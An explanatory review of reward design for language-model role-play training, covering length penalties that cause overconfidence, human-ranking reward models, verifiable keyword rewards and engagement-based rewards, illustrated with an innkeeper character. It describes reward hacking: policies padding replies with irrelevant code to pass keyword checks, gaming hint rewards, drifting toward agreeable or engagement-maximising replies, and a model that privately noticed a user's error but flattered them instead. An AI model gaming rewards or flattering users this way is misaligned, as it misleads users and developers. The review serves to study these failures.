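Removing one easy source of reward can make a policy rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this with a length penalty. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on general requests with GRPO, using a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a reply and ran each setting four times.

The largest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right, as the chance that it was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer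 who checked only that and reply length would have judged the penalty successful.

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the damage. Why it did so is less certain. The researchers argue that the policy cut hedges such as "I think" because they add length and because reward models score confident answers higher. The penalty may also have outweighed the reward for quality. In Zhou, Huang and colleagues' tests, the same Skywork model scored better replies an average of 9.15 points above worse ones, and here a reply could lose 8 points for 100 extra tokens. The model was also already one of the reward models least sensitive to length, so there was less bias to correct.

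The study also retested published corrections that adjust a reward model's scores for length. One of them cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of assistant prompts. But among replies to the *same* prompt, the four strongest reward models then scored shorter ones higher, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original. GRPO compares only replies to the same dialogue, so this bias would affect its rewards. In role-play, a correction could appear to remove length bias across a whole cast while the judge over-rewarded short replies from the narrator and long ones from Hobb, because the two biases would cancel out in the average.

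The study proves that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if researchers know the true quality of every reply. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the policy at the start of training. The test scores are therefore identical, but the results of training differ because the trained policies write replies that the test set doesn't represent. Of 30 published works on such corrections, none reported enough about the trained policy to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

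The experiment didn't involve characters, but a length penalty could go wrong in role-play. Suppose that a judge gives an extra 0.1 for every 50 words and 0.05 for each sigh. A policy can gain 0.05 either by adding 25 words of chatter or by writing "*sighs*". If a penalty cancels the length bonus exactly, the chatter no longer raises the score, but the sigh still adds 0.05. Hobb's replies would then get shorter, and sighs would make up a larger share of them.

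A length penalty could remove words that other characters need. A nervous clerk's "I, er, I suppose so" is longer than "Yes", so the penalty might make him sound sure of himself, much as it made the Llama model overconfident. Shorter replies could also be more agreeable. When eight models answered Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. The training runs showed no clear rise in this kind of agreement, but Hobb should not agree with travellers at all.

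A developer who adds a length penalty should therefore train one policy with it and one without, then compare the replies they write for the same characters. Counting sighs, hesitations and concessions to the user would reveal some substitutions. Separate counts for curt, nervous and talkative characters would show whether the penalty is making them sound alike. Human readers should also compare the replies, since they may notice a new habit that nobody thought to count. *Reward Bias Substitution* also recommends repeating such checks with at least two starting models, because a penalty that works on one may fail on another.

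## Trials of other sources of reward

Correcting a judge's bias for length or position still leaves a language model deciding what counts as good role-play. Some developers have instead based the reward on people's rankings of role-play, facts that a program can check, or what users do after reading a reply.

### Reward models trained on human rankings

Ding and colleagues trained their reward model, RoleRM, on rankings of five replies to the same dialogue. Annotators picked the best and the worst, then ordered the rest, and did this for about 35,000 dialogues. The Bradley-Terry formula needs pairs, so the researchers tried three ways of getting them from a ranking:

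| Pairs used | Pairs from five replies | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the ranking | 4 | Never settled reliably |
| Best and worst against all others | 7 | Early gain, then swings up and down |
| Every pair | 10 | Two rounds of improvement, then a slight decline |

They blame the failure of neighbouring pairs on weak and inconsistent updates. A rough calculation supports this. If each of the five replies were 0.5 better than the next on the Bradley-Terry scale, readers would prefer the better of two neighbours 62 per cent of the time, and the best reply to the worst 88 per cent of the time. At the start of training, a wrong label moves the scores as far as a right one, but in the opposite direction. In 100 labels on neighbours, the 38 wrong ones would therefore cancel 38 of the 62 right ones, leaving a net 24. For the best and worst replies, the net would be 76.

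The researchers next used majority votes and a second check to remove rankings that the annotators were unsure about. After this, the model kept its gains instead of declining when trained on every pair, and fluctuated less when trained on the best and worst replies. Several experts then reviewed the uncertain cases together. Ordering all five replies is hard even for experienced annotators, so the experts confirmed only the best and worst, and dropped a case if they couldn't decide. Adding the confirmed pairs improved the model again. However, the filtering removed legitimate disagreement as well as careless rankings, so RoleRM learned mostly from preferences that the annotators shared.

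The final version also trained on pairs from public role-play datasets and on about 106,500 general preference pairs. It scored 88.32 on RoleRMBench, 17.7 points above the best general reward model's 70.58. The margin of error is about three points, so luck can't explain the difference. The general data probably can't either, because most of it came from a Skywork dataset, and Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model of the same version scored only 51.97.

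It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to other role-play. RoleRM's training data and the benchmark draw on the same four datasets, though not the same dialogues, and both sets of annotators used the same seven abilities. The winning lines in the benchmark are also all rephrased human writing, so a reward model could score well just by recognising such writing. RoleRM may have learned to do this in training, since some of its training pairs probably compared an original line with a generated one. A test in which models wrote both replies would rule out this shortcut.

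The annotators' guide warns that length isn't quality and penalises replies that run much past 80 words, which should help against length bias. But it also counts empathy in a reply's favour and lists halting the conversation among the signs of the worst reply. If all five replies are mediocre, annotators are told to rank first the one that does most to keep the dialogue going. An annotator who followed this guide could rank "You're gone at dawn" last and the warm innkeeper's reply first, and RoleRM would learn to do the same.

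Ding and colleagues didn't train a policy with RoleRM, so it is unknown whether a policy could exploit RoleRM. Their appendix compares how well various models play characters, but it used existing models and scored them with GPT-4o.

### A margin based on the model's own expectations

The Bradley-Terry formula treats every pair alike, whether one reply is far better or the annotator more or less tossed a coin. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, proposed the *act-adaptive margin* to deal with this. Most reward models give up the ability to write text and only output a number. This one keeps both abilities and uses its own predictions of the text to set a margin for each pair:

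M = loss(rejected reply) − loss(preferred reply)

The loss is higher for text that the model finds less probable. Training then minimises

−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − M)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 on Hobb's terse reply and 2.5 on the warm one. If the annotator preferred the terse reply, M is 0.5. When the terse reply's reward is higher by 1, the penalty is then 0.47, up from 0.31 without the margin, so training widens the gap further. If the annotator preferred the warm reply, M is −0.5, and the penalty when that reply's reward is higher by 1 falls to 0.20. The model therefore learns more from labels that favor the reply with the lower loss.

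This makes sense if surprising labels are usually mistakes. In role-play, however, readers may prefer a line because it is unexpected. The margin could therefore strengthen the preference for probable text that researchers have already found in judges. The printed formula also sums the loss over all tokens, which makes long replies look improbable just because they are long. Averaging over tokens, as the example assumes, would avoid this.

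Fang and colleagues trained one reward model for consistency with the character's background and another for attractiveness, each on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs. With the plain formula, the models matched human labels on 56.5 and 55.1 per cent of test pairs. The full method raised this to 69.4 and 68.2 per cent. For characters absent from the training data, the plain models were near chance, at 50.8 and 52.0 per cent, and the full method reached 64.4 and 62.6 per cent. These percentages are consistent with tests of 500 pairs each, which would put the improvement well beyond sampling error. But the baseline was very weak, and the improved models still fail to match human labels on about a third of pairs.

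The full method also includes "self-evolution", in which the reward model selects unlabelled pairs for its own further training. This added only 0.8 to 1.8 points on average, which could be due to chance. It may even create a bias, because the researchers sometimes stripped the actions and expressions from the rejected reply to turn doubtful pairs into clear ones. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer replies that include actions and expressions, such as a sigh.

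Unlike Ding and colleagues, Fang and colleagues trained policies. They scored replies from six models with their reward model, then used the scored replies for direct preference optimisation. The table shows average scores on CharacterEval and on the English half of RoleplayEval, a new benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Policy and benchmark | Untrained | Plain formula | With margin | Full method |
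|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CharacterEval | 3.25 | 3.26 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, CharacterEval | 3.31 | 3.51 | 3.73 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoleplayEval | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.86 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RoleplayEval | 3.90 | 4.04 | 4.08 | 4.10 |

The margin helped in every case, and the better reward model produced better policies by these measures. The gains were much larger on CharacterEval, whose reward model may favour stage directions. On RoleplayEval, the smaller policy's score for empathy fell from 3.90 to 3.65. Across 200 samples, five people also preferred the larger policy to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a role-play model from ByteDance. They didn't compare it with the untrained Qwen model or with the policy trained on the plain formula, so their preferences don't show how much the margin contributed.

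### Rewarding facts that a program can check

Some questions to a character have right answers. In *RAIDEN-R1*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a reward from such questions because they considered language-model judges too subjective. In one example, the user remembers that the character comes from Fujian province and asks which city. The reply earns 1 if it contains "Fuzhou" or an accepted alternative, such as the city's nickname, and 0 otherwise.

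Language models still did much of the preparation. Claude 3.5 extracted the keywords. For the simplest questions, the researchers kept only keywords that appeared in reference answers from four different models. For questions with several acceptable wordings, another model wrote a short program to check replies, which the researchers kept if it agreed with that model's own verdicts more than 70 per cent of the time. Any mistakes were therefore made before training began, but the length or tone of a reply couldn't affect the check.

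The policy could still exploit the check with replies that contained the right keyword alongside irrelevant material, such as computer code. The researchers therefore added rules on format and on the proportion of Chinese characters.

Hobb's inn shows what a keyword leaves out. A traveller asks what a room costs, and the profile gives the price as two silver. The policy writes four replies:

| Hobb's reply | Reward | Advantage |
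|---|---|---|
| "Two silver. Pay now." | 1 | +0.58 |
| "Oh, you poor thing! Two silver, my dear, and I'll warm you some stew." | 1 | +0.58 |
| "It was two silver. For you, six." | 1 | +0.58 |
| *He jerks his thumb at the price chalked on the wall.* | 0 | −1.73 |

Training equally encourages the curt reply, the gushing reply and the reply that changes the price. It discourages only the gesture, even though the gesture is in character for Hobb. If all four replies had contained "two silver", every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing about acting from the group.

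Wang and colleagues ran this training on two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model: the ordinary model and one first trained to imitate prepared reasoning and replies. Claude 3.5 then graded both on six skills, only two of which the reward had covered. The figures are percentages of correct replies.

| Skill | Rewarded | Ordinary model: before | After | Prepared model: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
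| Facts from the profile | Yes | 86.59 | 88.04 | 71.74 | 82.97 |
| Memory of the conversation | Yes | 80.25 | 88.65 | 53.78 | 76.89 |
| Handling claims that contradict the profile | No | 84.75 | 81.36 | 63.56 | 62.71 |
| Staying within what the character could know | No | 62.77 | 51.44 | 48.78 | 36.59 |
| Moving a topic forward | No | 37.31 | 35.82 | 50.75 | 40.30 |
| Changing the topic | No | 86.84 | 84.21 | 92.11 | 86.84 |

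Both rewarded skills improved in both models, and all four unrewarded skills got worse. Wang and colleagues describe the ordinary model's results on the unrewarded skills as comparable to before. Some of the drops amount to one or two questions, but chance is unlikely to explain why all four skills declined in both models, and the ability to stay within the character's knowledge fell by more than eleven points in each. A policy that earns its reward by supplying facts may get worse at recognising when a character like Hobb wouldn't know the answer.

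In another case, a user congratulated a character on 385 awards when the profile said 374. The trained model's private reasoning mentioned the error, but its reply thanked the user without correcting it. Wang and colleagues thought this showed emotional intelligence, although it might count against the model in an evaluation. A keyword check can't show whether the correct number was left out tactfully or forgotten.

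### How a factual reward can change style

A reward that never examines style can still change it. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, analyse this for training with a penalty for straying from the reference model. In their simplified model, the best policy uses each style in proportion to

reference share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × success rate]

where the success rate is how often replies in that style pass the check. Suppose that Hobb is curt half the time and chatty half the time. His curt replies name the price in 60 per cent of cases, because he sometimes just points, and his chatty ones name it in 90 per cent. At β = 0.05, the best policy is curt 40 per cent of the time and chatty 60 per cent. The program only looked for "two silver", but chatty replies contain it more often.

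The researchers also trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Its score for consistency on a role-play benchmark fell from 3.19 to 3.06. When they added a randomly chosen persona to each prompt and kept the same reward, the score rose to 3.41. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model can lose some of its role-play ability when trained on an unrelated task, and that practice with varied personas helps prevent this.

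*VeriRole* (2026) adds a step before the reply, in which the policy writes down a "hint" from the profile or conversation. The reward depends partly on whether it chose the right material. A secondary account, Papernotes' *VeriRole*, gives the example of a user who asks Sherlock Holmes for his address. The ideal hint is "221B Baker Street", copied exactly. The hint's score depends on its similarity to the ideal one, multiplied by

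1 − d / (d + length of the ideal hint)

where d is the difference in length. If the policy copies ten words to be sure of including the three that matter, d is 7 and this factor is 0.3. The penalty makes it harder to score well by reciting the whole profile.

After this training, the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by 18.9 per cent on the RAIDEN benchmark but by 4.55 per cent on CharacterEval, which covers more aspects of role-play. Papernotes reports that the method gives no accuracy reward in open-ended categories, such as changing the topic, to avoid restricting creativity. In those categories the reward depends on the hint and the format, and barely constrains the reply itself. Hobb's policy could write "curt" as its hint, earn the reward and then greet the traveller warmly.

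### Separate rewards for style

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRPO*, argue that ordinary GRPO makes characters sound alike. When every reply in a group is generic, the least generic still gets a positive advantage. For example, if Hobb's style scores are usually around 0.60 and a group gets 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36, GRPO gives the last reply an advantage of +1.34.

CRPO computes separate advantages for the task and for style, then combines them. It compares each style score with the character's past average instead of the group's. If Hobb's past scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the last reply gets a style advantage of −2.4. CRPO also adds a reply written without the profile to each group, as an example of how not to sound. If six replies score 0.50 for style and the one without the profile scores 0.20, GRPO's formula gives each of the six an advantage of +0.41 and the other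 −2.45.

The paper is inconsistent about how the two ideas fit together. One passage describes comparing the style scores within the group after comparing them with the past average. The second comparison would completely undo the first, which only shifts and rescales the whole group's scores and so makes no difference in GRPO. Of the two ideas, only the generic reply would then affect training.

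The two rewards come from the same team's *Character-R1* (2026). One checks whether the policy's reasoning identifies what matters in the current turn, such as memory or emotion. The other measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply, so it shares some of the known weaknesses of BLEU and ROUGE.

These are scores on CharacterBench for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Average | Character's attributes | Character's behaviour | Human-likeness | Engagement |
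|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 4.56 | 3.82 | 3.45 | 3.27 |
| GRPO | 3.83 | 4.19 | 4.09 | 3.41 | 3.30 |
| CRPO | 4.04 | 4.99 | 4.47 | 3.30 | 3.13 |

GRPO made the character's attributes less consistent, but it improved behaviour and barely changed human-likeness or engagement. This is weak evidence of a general loss of style. CRPO scored much better on attributes and behaviour, but it left the model less human-like and less engaging than before training. It also scored lower than GRPO on both of these measures, although Tang and colleagues claim it has a substantial lead on them. Seven of the ten general reinforcement-learning methods in their comparison, including GRPO, also reduced human-likeness. Training can apparently make a model match a character's profile more closely while making it sound less like a person.

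This test favours CRPO because its training examples also came from CharacterBench, and the kinds of focus that earned a reward correspond to the benchmark's dimensions. However, four graduate students also preferred CRPO's conversations in a blind comparison. They counted a win only when one model was better at both knowledge and style, so the result is harder to attribute to facts alone.

### Rewards from what users do

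An app for role-play can also learn from its users without asking them to judge anything. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to friends, mentors and fictional characters played by language models. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on whether the user kept talking, whether they pressed a button to get a different reply, and how many stars they gave when the app asked.

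The chatbot wrote several replies, typically four, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. The company didn't train the chatbot itself on these rewards. Choosing the best of four limits the effect of a bias because it can make a reply at most four times as common as it was, whereas training has no such limit.

Chai tested the system by giving it to some users and the unmodified chatbot to others. The reward models increased the average length of a conversation by up to 70 per cent, and the number of new users who stayed with the app by more than 30 per cent. Each tenfold increase in data added about eleven percentage points to the gain in length. Few studies of role-play can report such large effects on real users. The results show that the system kept users talking, but they do not show whether it played characters any better.

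Rewards based on user engagement depend heavily on how replies are labelled. The simplest method labels a reply as engaging if the user answers it, so the last reply in a conversation gets a bad label even if it was good and the user just went to bed. These bad labels are mostly noise, but goodbyes nearly always come last, so the reward model can learn to score them low. A model trained on this reward to play Hobb, an innkeeper who wants his guests gone by morning, would keep finding reasons for them to stay.

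Suppose that 73 readers in 100 think the terse reply portrays Hobb better, but users answer it 85 per cent of the time and the warm reply 95 per cent. Neither group is mistaken, since most people would want to know more about the rider. A reward for continued conversation would favour the warm reply, and training with that reward would make Hobb friendly and lead him to keep mentioning mysterious riders.

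The number of messages a user sends in a session, which Irvine and colleagues use as their measure, doesn't always favour warmth, either. If a traveller asks the price and Hobb answers "What's it to you?", the traveller could send three messages, where "Two silver" would have got one.

Users' behaviour may be better evidence of a character's appeal than any judge's score, since appeal means holding people's interest. Using it also avoids a judge's bias toward its own writing. But it can't replace a reward for fidelity, and people may talk to a character for hours out of loneliness or habit.

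Detailed trials of this kind seem to have been rare since 2023. CHAI's *Applied Research* page lists reward models and direct preference optimisation among its methods, and engagement and monetisation as its measures of success. The technology publication Latent Space calls the app the world's largest arena for testing language models against each other on users, specialised in keeping users chatting.

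An app could collect evidence on portrayal with little extra effort. Chai already asked users to give star ratings to about 5 per cent of replies, but a star rating combines enjoyment with everything else the user judges about the reply. For some of those replies, the app could also show the character's profile and ask, "Does this sound like Hobb?"
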